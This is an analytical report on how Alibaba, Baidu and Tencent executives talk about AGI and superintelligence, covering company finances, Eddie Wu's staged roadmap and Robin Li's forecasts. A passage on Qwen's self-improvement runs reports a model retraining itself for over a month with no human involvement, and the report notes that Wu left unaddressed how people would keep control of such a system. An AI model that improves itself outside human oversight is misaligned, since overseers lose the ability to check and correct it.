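# Alibaba's 2025 roadmap to superintelligence and the more cautious positions of Baidu and Tencent

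## The three companies and how to read a timeline claim

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are three of China's largest internet companies. They started between 1998 and 2000, and the Chinese press for years grouped them under the initials BAT. All three now train large AI models and rent out computing power, but their leaders talk about the future of AI differently. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, laid out three stages leading to artificial superintelligence. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had earlier put human-level AI more than ten years away, and Tencent's leaders have mostly talked about products.

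These remarks are hard to compare directly because the companies make money in different ways, the key terms are vague in both English and Chinese, and some of the remarks that seem to be about timing are not.

### What each company sells

Alibaba is mainly a shopping company. It runs the online marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, an on-demand delivery business for meals and groceries, and the cross-border sites AliExpress and Alibaba.com. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports e-commerce revenue of RMB 205.9 billion for the three months, about 72% of the total for all segments before subtracting sales between them. The largest part is "customer management", roughly what merchants pay for advertising and commissions. A second segment, which designs chips and runs the AI cloud that rents computing power and models to other organisations, brought in RMB 48.4 billion.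 Its revenue reached RMB 61.0 billion the next quarter, up 53% from a year earlier, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) in the newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times). Wu, who also took charge of the cloud business in 2023, speaks for the company most often on AI. Joe Tsai, a co-founder and the chairman, is the other main spokesman.

Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging and payments app known inside China as Weixin. Its third-quarter filing, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), reports 1.449 billion monthly active accounts across the two versions in September 2026. Games are the largest source of revenue, and Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) lists RMB 241.6 billion from domestic and international games, nearly a third of the total. Advertising made up 19%. Another 31% came from a segment that combines payments, lending and wealth management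 with cloud services, and Tencent gives no separate revenue figure for cloud. The company says its "highly resilient and cash-generative core businesses" fund its AI investments. Pony Ma (Ma Huateng in company releases) is chairman and chief executive. Martin Lau, the president, answers many of the analysts' questions on strategy, and Dowson Tong, who has long run the cloud and business-services group, talks about what corporate customers want.

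Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and has relied on search advertising for most of its history, but that business is shrinking. Total revenue fell 3% in 2025, and in its *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026), Baidu attributed the decline to its "Legacy Business", mostly traditional advertising. Baidu also sells cloud computing, document and storage software, and rides in driverless taxis under the name Apollo Go. Robin Li, co-founder, chairman and chief executive, is by far its most prominent voice.

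By the third quarter of 2026, Baidu was attributing 53% of its revenue outside video streaming to AI, according to *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), a report on the results in the business newspaper 中国商报. Online marketing had fallen 22% in a year, and the main Baidu app had lost about 104 million monthly users. The same report puts online marketing at nearly 48% of that revenue. The two shares leave almost no room for Baidu's other businesses, probably because both include about RMB 2.4 billion of "AI-native" advertising. Baidu compiles its AI category from unaudited internal accounts, so the 53% depends partly on what the company chooses to include.

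| | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest full year | to March 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Revenue, RMB billion | 1,023.7 | 751.8 | 129.1 |
| Revenue, US$ billion (approx.) | 148 | 107 | 18 |
| Net profit for shareholders, RMB billion | 105.9 | 224.8 | 5.6 |
| Revenue, July–September 2026, RMB billion | 271.5 | 207.3 | 30.8 |
| Change on a year earlier | +10% | +8% | −1% |

Alibaba's annual figures come from its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*. Baidu's latest quarterly change comes from 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026), which also shows that about RMB 6 billion of Baidu's revenue that quarter came from iQIYI, its video-streaming subsidiary. Alibaba's revenue is about eight times Baidu's, and Tencent's is nearly six times Baidu's.

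The companies rank differently by profit. Tencent earned about twice as much as Alibaba on three quarters of the revenue. Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting, because Alibaba counts the full price of goods it sells directly, while a marketplace commission or a game purchase carries little cost of goods. One-off items also distort profit. Gains on Alibaba's shareholdings lifted its net profit in a year when its operating income fell 64%, and Baidu's profit would have been RMB 19.4 billion without a large write-down of its assets. Even with these distortions, it is probably still true that Tencent can pay for a lot of AI out of current earnings, Alibaba can pay for a lot with more strain, and Baidu has much less to spend.

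### AGI and ASI, in English and in Chinese

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across most fields. Both definitions are imprecise. "Most" could mean 51% of office tasks or 95%, and "about as well as people" could mean as well as an average worker or a good specialist. Some speakers add requirements, such as learning a new job without retraining or coping with the physical world. Two executives who agree on every fact about current systems can give dates a decade apart because one uses a stricter definition.

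Translation makes timeline claims more ambiguous. The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use", and Chinese companies also apply it to any broad language model, as opposed to one built for medicine or law. A sentence about *tongyong* AI may therefore refer to human-level intelligence or to a product already on sale. Speakers often avoid this confusion by saying the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence, but that doesn't specify how they define AGI.

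ASI is usually 超级人工智能 (*chaoji rengong zhineng*). *Chaoji* is the everyday "super" of "supermarket" and "super app", and it turns up constantly in marketing.

Chinese verbs carry no tense, and the common auxiliary 会 (*hui*) can mean either "will" or "is likely to", so when an executive is quoted in an English headline as declaring that AI *will* surpass people, the original Chinese statement may have been milder.

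### Four kinds of statement

Suppose the head of an invented company, Heron Computing, makes these four remarks in the course of a year:

- A dated forecast: "By 2033 AI will do most office work as well as our own staff."
- A staged roadmap without dates: "First AI answers questions, then it runs whole projects, and after that it designs its successors."
- A declared corporate goal: "Heron exists to build AGI."
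- A remark about priorities: "Next year our engineers go to the invoicing software, because customers pay for it."

One person could make all four statements in a single speech without contradiction. Press coverage tends to group them as "Heron's view of AGI", but only the forecast about 2033 is a timeline claim in the full sense, a public statement about when or how soon AGI or ASI will arrive.

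A dated forecast is informative because it can turn out wrong, but many such forecasts give only one end of a range. "More than ten years away" sets an earliest date but no latest one, so someone who expects AGI in 2037 and someone who never expects it could both have said it in 2026. The earliest date also shifts when the phrase is repeated. A speaker who used it in 2024 ruled out AGI before 2034, and repeating it in 2026 moves that date to 2036.

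The roadmap commits Heron only to the order of the three stages. If they arrive at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the claim is that *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃, which holds whether the gaps are two years or forty. A roadmap gives some information about timing if the speaker adds where the world now stands on it or attaches a year to one of the stages. Calling the last stage "certain" expresses confidence that it will happen without indicating when.

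A remark about priorities is the easiest kind to read too much into. Heron could expect AGI in 2028 and still have engineers working on invoicing, because it may need the revenue until then.

The corporate goal is where pursuit and expectation come apart, and a rough calculation shows how. Say a programme of models and data centres costs *C*, and earns *R* from ordinary customers along the way. The company puts a probability *p* on AGI arriving in *T* years and paying it a prize worth *V*, and it discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*. With *C* and *R* both in today's money, going ahead makes sense if

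*R* + *pV* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *C*.

In a made-up example, a programme costs 100 and has an even chance of reaching AGI, which would be worth 1,000, and the discount rate is 8%. If AGI is twenty years off, that prospect is worth about 107 today, so the programme just pays for itself without any ordinary customers. At thirty years the prospect is worth only about 50, and the programme loses money on AGI alone. But if the same servers and models earn 60 from ordinary customers in the meantime, the total comes to 110 and the programme pays for itself again. The most important case is when *R* is bigger than *C*, because the company should then build regardless of what it believes about AGI, and we can't infer anything about *p* or *T* from its decision to build.

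Conversely, a company might expect AGI within a few years but not try to build it, because it believes it can rent another company's model or use an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It would plan to control the customer relationships instead. From outside, that company would look much like one that is sceptical of AGI.

### What statements, spending and products can show about belief

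Outsiders can only infer what Wu, Li and Ma actually expect from what the executives say, what their companies spend money on, what they build, and how they organize their staff.

Statements are the only one of these that can include a date or a definition. They are also easy to make, and the speaker usually wants something from the audience. A chief executive whose company rents out computing power has a commercial reason to predict high demand for it. Old remarks may also be out of date, because a speaker who changes his mind need not announce it. In its results announcement, Baidu extends its standard legal warning about forward-looking statements to oral remarks by its officers, and disclaims any general duty to update them. So Li's silence about a past forecast doesn't mean he still holds it.

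The wording of earnings-call quotations is sometimes unreliable because many come from automatic transcripts, which can be poor. The summary attached to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) calls Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, "QN". AllMind's *Q3 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call* introduces Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, as "Pauline Ma". Transcription software can also drop a "probably" from a sentence about AGI, and a reader would have no way to notice. The original Chinese, or a recording, is a much better source than a neat English quotation.

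Spending is harder to fake than a timeline claim, because capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and data centres) appears in company accounts and a company that overspends loses money. But changes in spending can mislead as a measure of belief in AGI, because they often have other causes. Alibaba's capital expenditure in the June quarter of 2026 was 75% higher than a year before. The company attributed this partly to fluctuations in procurement cycles, higher prices for chip components, and extra general-purpose processors for customers it expects to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by using software tools). Higher prices raise spending even if the company buys the same machines. Tencent's 2025 capital expenditure was heading below its earlier guidance because of the availability of AI chips, with no change of strategy, according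 to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

By the calculation above, spending is evidence about AGI only to the extent that it exceeds what ordinary customer demand would justify. Alibaba's cloud revenue is growing at 53%, so ordinary demand could justify a lot of spending. Spending that continued after demand stopped growing would be much stronger evidence.

A company's products and organisation show what it can do and which teams its managers are willing to fund. In mid-2026 Alibaba gathered its model laboratories, the consumer Qwen app and a workplace agent called QwenWork into one segment, AI Labs and Applications. In the June quarter that segment took in RMB 3.3 billion and lost RMB 13.9 billion on the company's adjusted measure of profit. Part of that loss, which was about four times revenue, may be a bet on the distant future, but Alibaba doesn't publish how much of it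 goes on research and how much on winning users. In the previous quarter the company had listed the cost of attracting people to the Qwen app, an ordinary consumer marketing expense, among the reasons for its negative cash flow.

Department names deserve the least weight. Baidu's chief executive had said human-level AI was more than a decade away, yet the company now has a Personal Super Intelligence Business Group. The group consists of Baidu Wenku, a document library, and Baidu Drive, a file storage service.

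## Alibaba's statements: Eddie Wu's three stages

### AGI as the "primary objective"

Eddie Wu told investors on Alibaba's earnings call of 20 February 2025 that the company's main aim in AI was to build AGI. His prepared remarks, which Alibaba (2025) published, listed three areas of investment for the next three years: cloud and AI infrastructure, AI models and the applications built on them, and AI features for existing businesses. AGI does not appear in them. Wu brought it up after Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citigroup, asked how much Alibaba would spend and how the spending would affect profits. He began his reply by explaining why he was investing so heavily. "The pursuit of AGI is our primary objective," he said, in the interpreter's English transcribed in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Fortune (2025) and Alibaba's own article about the call have the same phrase, so it isn't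 a transcription error, though all three may rely on the same interpreter.

Wu's standard for AGI was AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities. This wording is less reliable, because the interpreter started a different sentence, apologised and began again. Taken literally, the standard is more demanding than the usual one, since human capabilities include physical ones.

Wu then argued that AGI could influence or even replace half of global GDP, because pay for mental and physical work makes up about half of GDP and AGI could do most of that work. If that happened, he said, the AI industry would very likely become the largest in the world.

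Employers now pay people roughly half of GDP, but that figure is a poor guide to what AI companies could earn. If AI did every paid task for a tenth of the present price, its sellers would take in about 5% of today's GDP, and their customers would save the other 45%. Competition between sellers could push the 5% down further. The total gains could still be very large, which is all Wu needed to justify a big investment, but it doesn't follow that Alibaba would collect much of them.

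The next analyst, Alex Yao of JPMorgan, suggested that free models such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, had moved the profits from models to computing power. Wu mostly agreed. He said the differences between models were narrowing, that every model needs a cloud to run on, and that renting out cloud computing was the clearest way to make money from AI. He had already told Yap that he expected clouds to generate 95% of all tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. He now compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid. Rent from the cloud is *R* in the earlier calculation about Heron Computing, the revenue that can justify data centres even if AGI never arrives.

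He also said that nobody could yet see clearly how companies would earn money from future models. He said a time when models could replace engineers and scientists would be "a different stage of development", and seven months later he presented a list of stages.

### From learning to self-iteration

Wu presented the list on 24 September 2025 in Hangzhou, in the opening speech of the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives a full English translation. Wu described AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, whose purpose was to free people from 80% of routine work. In February, the 80% had been a share of human capabilities, which is probably a harder target. He described ASI as a system that goes beyond human cognition and can improve itself. Most definitions of ASI don't require self-improvement and would include a system that beat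 every human expert but never changed.

The Chinese names in the table come from 李 (2025), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*.

| Stage | Chinese name | Relation to people | Where Wu placed it in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | 智能涌现 | Learns from them | The main theme of recent years |
| Autonomous action | 自主行动 | Assists them | The present |
| Self-iteration | 自我迭代 | Surpasses them | Next, with no year |

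At the "emergence of intelligence" stage, chatbots can hold a conversation, work out what somebody wants, answer questions and reason through several steps. Wu said that the internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and that models acquired general abilities by training on this text. As evidence that the stage was well advanced, he cited AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To move to the next stage, models had to learn to use tools. A model that can operate other software can, for example, book a delivery instead of only explaining how to book one.

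In the autonomous action stage, people set a goal and AI breaks it into parts, uses or makes the tools it needs, and carries out the work. Wu said the world was early in this stage, because agents still mostly handled short, standardised tasks. He thought coding would let them take on longer ones. An agent that can write and test its own programs isn't limited to existing tools, and Wu said it could in theory solve infinitely complex problems, much as an engineering team does. He called better coding a necessary step towards AGI. He also imagined a time when agents and robots outnumber people. As they spread, AI would connect to most real-world settings and data, which Wu considered the condition for the next stage.

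Self-iteration depends on two things, one of which is raw data. Wu argued that outside mathematics, coding and writing, AI mostly learns from summaries made by people, and that it can't get far beyond people while it depends on those summaries. His example was a carmaker's chief executive planning next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings. He said an AI given the same surveys would struggle, but one with all the underlying data from the vehicles might design a much better car than the human teams could. Wu said self-driving software had already moved from hand-written rules to learning directly from sensor data.

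The other is self-learning. Wu expected models to build their own training infrastructure, improve the supply of training data and upgrade their own architecture, or internal design. They would also keep learning while in use, with every interaction adjusting them slightly. After countless rounds of this, AI would become an early form of ASI, and technological progress would speed up beyond what people can imagine. Wu was optimistic about living alongside such a system and compared it to the way programmers can give an instruction and find the software finished the next morning. He didn't discuss how people would keep control of a system that redesigns itself.

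afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached ASI, and described the whole speech as devoted to it. The second part of that is an exaggeration, since about half of the speech concerns operating systems, cloud platforms and Alibaba's products.

### No date for AGI or ASI

Wu gave no year for either, though he called AGI a certainty (确定性事件 in 李's report, "inevitable" in the Geopolitechs translation). The time spans in the speech concern investment. Wu expected the world to invest more than $4 trillion in AI over five years, mentioned Alibaba's three-year plan of RMB 380 billion, and forecast that the company's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

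The 2032 forecast comes closest to a timeline claim, because Wu added that investment on this scale would help to "welcome the era of ASI". This does not imply ASI by about 2032, though some listeners may have taken it that way. The statement would be just as true if ASI came in 2045 with the help of the data centres of 2032.

He did suggest that AI was advancing fast, saying it had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD in about three years. He also said the world's use of tokens was doubling every two to three months, which is growth of 16 to 64 times a year. Token use is weak evidence about ASI, though. If a company halves the price of a model and its customers ask three times as many questions, token use triples even though the model hasn't improved.

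In the speech, Wu described a series of stages and identified the current one, but he set no dates by which his prediction could be proved wrong. A reasonable guess is that he expected ASI within a few decades at most, and perhaps much sooner, but the speech doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### Models as the operating system, the cloud as the computer

The rest of the speech is about who will supply all this AI, and it rests on two comparisons with the personal computer.

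Wu predicted that large models would take the role of an operating system such as Windows, which sits between a computer's hardware and the programs people use. People would say what they want in ordinary language, and a model would find or write the software and direct the computing power. In his analogy, natural language is the programming language, agents are the programs, and context, the text a model is working with, is the memory. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, corresponds to the wiring that links a computer to its devices. Because anyone could make software by describing it, Wu expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions.

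In the Geopolitechs translation, model platforms replace today's operating systems. GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025) quotes a milder version, in which models take over the role of Windows and Linux between people and the digital world but do not replace them. This version is easier to believe because a data centre running large models still needs Linux or a similar operating system.

Even so, the comparison has a problem that Wu had pointed to in February. Windows gave Microsoft market power because programs written for it didn't run on other systems. If the differences between models are narrowing, customers can switch between them, and no model maker gets that kind of power. Mark Collier, who runs the PyTorch Foundation (PyTorch is a widely used set of open tools for building AI), made a related point at Alibaba Cloud's own forum during the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference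 in Shanghai. According to 赵 in *阿里云WAIC论坛*, Collier said that models were no longer the only core of an AI system. He expected companies to use several models at once and to keep their agents independent of any one of them. In that case, the software that manages the agents looks more like an operating system than the model does.

But Wu's plan may not need lock-in. He wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba can likewise release open-weight models for free and rent out the servers that run them, and it still gets paid when customers run another company's model on those servers.

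That makes the second comparison, the cloud as the next computer, more important commercially. Wu argued that each person might one day have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock. Serving them would take a lot of energy, millions of processors working together, and expertise in everything from chips to models, so there might be "only five or six" such cloud platforms in the world.

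This makes economic sense up to a point, because a large cloud spreads its costs over more customers. On the February call, Wu had named scale as a particular advantage while companies were still building. He also ranked Alibaba fourth among the world's cloud providers, so a world with five or six platforms has room for Alibaba but not for many of its competitors. Nothing in the speech supports the specific figure of five or six, however. Governments that want data kept at home, or that distrust foreign suppliers, could keep dozens of national clouds alive at a higher cost. Wu also expected models to run on all kinds of devices with their own memory, and clouds earn nothing from tasks that a phone or a car handles by itself. The two views are compatible if devices do the small jobs and clouds do the large ones, which is probably what he meant.

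### Does self-iteration follow from autonomous action?

In Wu's roadmap, the spread of agents leads to ASI. Agents are useful, so companies adopt them everywhere, which gives AI access to raw data about the world. Models trained on this data find patterns that people have missed, then use their engineering skill to improve themselves.

Useful agents may not give their supplier access to data from the physical world. An agent that pays a carmaker's bills has access to the bills, but the data from the cars belongs to the carmaker, which has a good reason to keep it from an outside model supplier whose next customer might be a competitor. Collecting physical data also takes sensors and robots, which spread more slowly than software.

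An agent that works in a factory for a year also doesn't necessarily learn from what it sees, because a model's parameters normally change only when somebody retrains it. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, discussed this in Shanghai two weeks before Wu's speech. He called experience the foundation of all intelligence, which is close to Wu's view. But he added that using its full power would take continual learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn), "which we don't yet have", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). Wu describes every interaction adjusting the model, which would require somebody to solve these problems.

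The biggest gap is how an AI would know it had done better. Sutton describes experience as three signals passing between an agent and the world: the agent's observations, its actions and its rewards. Raw data supplies only observations. A carmaker's records might show that drivers rarely open the sunroof, but they can't show whether the same people would have bought a car without one. To find out, the company has to build and sell one, which takes years and gives one answer at a time.

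Wu said AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created those fields entirely and recorded them in text. Another explanation is that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a model can practise millions of times with immediate feedback. The fast progress in writing fits Wu's explanation better, because nobody can check an essay that way. If Wu is right, models should improve quickly in fields such as car design or biology once they have the raw data, whereas if checking matters more, they will improve where tests are quick and cheap, and raw data will help much less elsewhere.

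Self-driving is an inconclusive example because driving systems that learn from sensor data have mostly learned from recordings of human drivers. These recordings can teach a car to drive as people do, but driving much better requires simulation, trial and error, or some other source of reward.

Alibaba Cloud's founder has since made a narrower version of the data argument, that the next generation of foundation models needs scientific data (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud founder*). Scientific data is a better candidate than survey answers or vehicle logs because much of it comes from experiments, where somebody changed one thing and measured the result. However, the supply is limited by how fast laboratories can produce it.

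Raw physical data is therefore probably not enough for self-iteration. It may also be unnecessary, at least at first, because a model can work on its own training inside a data centre.

### Qwen's self-improvement runs

Alibaba reported such work at the next Apsara Conference, in September 2026, under the name recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves the process that produces models and the improved model then does the same. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model finds its own weaknesses from feedback, designs experiments, builds training data, judges the results and starts again. Wu now presented this cycle as the concrete method for reaching superintelligence.

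Qwen3.8-Max, then one of Alibaba's strongest models, ran this cycle for more than a month with no human involvement and completed 33 rounds. Its score from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines many benchmarks into one index, rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba's press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), attributes the gain to both the cycle and post-training techniques, the tuning that follows a model's main training.

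The model also adapted and tuned the software that runs a smaller Qwen model on a new Alibaba chip it had not encountered before. The chip's output rose by 96%, which roughly halves the computing time per token. In a chip-design test, the model worked from the written specification of a real component for more than 60 hours and called chip-design programs over 10,000 times. The final layout took up 42% less area.

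These results are good evidence for part of Wu's 2025 argument. He had said that agents mostly handled short, standard tasks and that coding would lead to longer ones, and a year later an agent ran for a month. The model also set up its own training process and built its own training data, which are two of the three kinds of self-learning he had predicted. The experiments don't include the third, in which a model redesigns its own architecture.

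They offer no support for the part about raw data. All the work took place in software, and a computer could measure the result of each job as a benchmark score, tokens per second or the area of a circuit. This is what the checking explanation predicts. Learning continuously from use, as Sutton and Wu both described, would be a different achievement from repeated retraining.

It is harder to judge whether the process speeds up. Suppose, generously, that all five points came from the 33 rounds, and that each round gains *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is 1, every round adds the same amount, and another 33 rounds add another 5 points. If *k* is 0.9, the easy improvements are running out, and the next 33 rounds add only about 0.15 of a point. If *k* is 1.05, each improvement makes the next slightly easier, and the next 33 rounds add about 25 points. Wu's self-iteration requires something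 like the last case. A rise from 40 to 45 fits all three equally well, and distinguishing them would require the scores after each round or a second run starting from the improved model.

### What changed after September 2025

Wu restated the stages in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. zhangxinyue (2025), reporting for the technology site TMTPost, lists them as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. "AGI" had replaced "autonomous action". If the two names mean the same thing, the world is already in the AGI stage, because in September Wu had placed the present in the "autonomous action" stage. But in September he had also spoken of AGI as still to come. He may only have wanted simpler labels for a general audience. Quotations from the two speeches could support either the claim that Wu thinks AGI has begun or the claim that he thinks it is still ahead.

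Alibaba mostly described AI to investors as a business. Its March 2026 results announcement called AI "one of our primary growth engines" (Alibaba, 2026). On the August 2026 earnings call, Wu explained why the company had to own so much equipment, and his reasons did not depend on ASI. He said that software subscriptions, access to models and processor rental all depend on AI computing centres, and that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building them. 每日经济新闻's *阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (2026), a newspaper report from that year's Apsara Conference, includes the remark.

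At the conference on 22 September 2026, Wu described the future in a new way, as an era of "machine intelligence" measured by the quantity of thinking. He said machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people today and will eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as people, which implies growth of about 33,000 times. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that the machines' share of all thinking will grow tens of thousands of times, which can't be right because a share can't exceed 100%. The press release compares machine thinking with human thinking, which makes the figures consistent. They also match Wu's forecast that machines will eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work.

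Wu gave no year for the thousandfold figure, and his other numbers imply very different dates. Growth of 33,000 times is about fifteen doublings. At the pace he quoted for tokens in 2025, a doubling every two to three months, that would take between two and a half and four years, ending by about 2030. But his new target for Alibaba's data centres, more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, is only about four times what the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates they have now. If other companies expand at a similar rate, new data centres would provide two of the fifteen doublings by 2032, and the other thirteen would have to come from better chips and cheaper models.

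A thousand times as much thinking at the level of an ordinary office assistant wouldn't be superintelligence, but Wu also expected quality to rise and spoke of millions of AI scientists and experts in every field. He used the history of electricity to argue that the important products had yet to appear. 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) quotes his comparison of today's chatbots and coding tools to the electric lighting of 1882, when few people could have imagined a refrigerator or a television. He concluded that the power stations had to come first, which for AI meant models, chips and cloud.

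Superintelligence remained part of Alibaba's plans. The company was already training Qwen 4 and described its successors, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, as steps towards ASI, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. In 2025 Wu had presented self-iteration as the next stage. By late 2026 Alibaba was running experiments on it, so in practice his position had moved forward, though he still gave no date.

At the same conference, Joe Tsai, the chairman, instead emphasized using AI at scale and raising productivity across thousands of industries. He explained the conference's theme as "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation". His remarks are consistent with Wu's, since Tsai was talking about what customers should do with AI now and Wu mostly about where it leads. Both messages also help to sell computing power. But someone who read only Tsai's remarks would probably think Alibaba put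 applications first.

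## Baidu's statements: Robin Li on distant AGI and applications first

### "More than 10 years away"

On 22 May 2024, sixteen months before Wu's speech in Hangzhou, Robin Li said he thought AGI was more than ten years away, while some people were saying two years or five. He was speaking with Maurice Lévy, the chairman of the advertising group Publicis, at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. NBC Bay Area quotes him at length and contrasts the remark with a forecast by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, that AGI would probably be available by 2026. The quotations appear to be in Li's own English, so they avoid the translation problems that affect most of Wu's remarks.

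Li defined AGI as a computer or AI that can be as smart as a human, and added that the term sometimes means smarter. He did not specify which tasks such a system would have to do or what kind of person it would have to match, so two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it was AGI. Wu gave a figure, 80% of human capabilities, though it is hard to measure.

He expected a long wait because the best models of 2024 were far from human intelligence and nobody knew how to get there. The first reason supports a late date, but the second mostly supports a wide range of dates, because the missing idea could turn up next year or in fifty years. Li said something similar in Dubai the following February, according to the World Governments Summit's *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025): "You just don't know when and where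 innovation comes." If he is right, it's hard to be confident that AGI won't come within ten years.

Li was cautious only about how soon AGI would arrive. Like Wu, he wanted AI to advance faster. He complained in Paris that it was improving too slowly, and said this was his fear. In a later interview he said regulators should stay half a step behind the technology so as not to hold it back.

### The estimate after 2024

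Li's Paris forecast ruled out AGI before May 2034 but set no latest date. He may have added one later that year. Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst* reports that he said AI would be smarter than humans in 10 to 30 years, which would put the latest date at 2054. However, the article paraphrases him in a passage about job losses, and he may have been estimating when AI would displace workers on a large scale. The range is therefore weak evidence of his views on AGI, since employers could take years to adopt AGI and a system well short of it could displace many workers.

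Li gave his clearest later remarks in an interview with Time magazine at the Baidu World conference in November 2025, published two months afterwards as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). Asked about American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Li said he wasn't even convinced that there was such a thing as AGI, in the sense of one model that suits every purpose and is "better than anyone at every aspect". He said he didn't think about AGI a lot, and that Baidu trained models to solve the problems of its own applications.

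Li's two remarks don't show whether his expectations changed, because he defined AGI differently each time. In Paris, AGI only had to be as smart as a human, and he thought it was more than ten years away. In 2025, it had to beat everyone at everything, which is closer to ASI, and he suggested it might never arrive. Somebody could expect human-level AI by 2030 and still doubt that a single model will ever be best at everything.

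Another answer in the same interview suggests that Li's expectations did shift towards faster progress. When Campbell asked how AI would transform society in ten years' time, Li said this was very hard to imagine, because a year earlier he couldn't have imagined AI looking as powerful as it did now. Eighteen months before the interview, he had called progress too slow. His surprise at one year of progress gives him less reason to rule anything out over the next ten.

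Li doesn't appear to have given a date for AGI since. Reports of his two main appearances in November 2026, at Baidu World in Beijing and at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) CEO Summit in Shenzhen, contain no AGI forecast. He seems to have stopped giving the ten-year estimate without shortening or withdrawing it, so citing it in late 2026 as his current view means relying on a remark that is two and a half years old.

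### Testing the estimate with the Remote Labor Index

Evidence about current systems can make a claim about 2034 more or less likely, though no test in 2026 can refute it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence by measuring how much paid computer work an AI agent can do alone to a professional standard. It uses 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers, in fields that include architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

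An agent receives the brief and files and submits its own version. Three people independently compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. Many of the failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted files, drew floor plans that didn't match the sketches provided, and in one case made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Just over a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. With a sample of this size, chance could move that score by about six percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the increase.

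Better models account for only part of the rise in scores. When the index's publishers tested three newer models in mid-2026, they also used stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, according to their announcement on Human Progress. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how fast the models themselves improved. This matters less for testing Li's estimate, because a computer system that could do human work would count as AGI whether its ability came from the model or from the software around it.

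By the standard of the index, Li was right to dismiss the two-year forecasts. The two years after his talk ended in May 2026, and even that November the best agent failed on almost 59% of the projects. The five-year forecasts look much better. The odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1 success for every 39 failures to roughly 7 for every 10. At the same pace, another 27-fold increase would bring the automation rate to 95% around the end of 2027. This trend is crude because it rests on two data points, and the remaining projects are probably harder. But even if the next increase took three times as long, it would be complete by early 2030, four years before Li's earliest date.

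A score of 95% wouldn't necessarily mean AGI, though. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and covered 23. They left out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, teamwork such as project management, and jobs whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They warn that an AI scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the work they excluded.

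The briefs also make the projects easier than ordinary jobs. The professional who did the original work supplied the brief and the files, so the agent starts with everything it needs. In most jobs, someone has to find out what the customer wants, notice when it changes and remember it from month to month. Li made a related point when he told Time that even an Einstein would struggle to solve a problem without knowing it exists.

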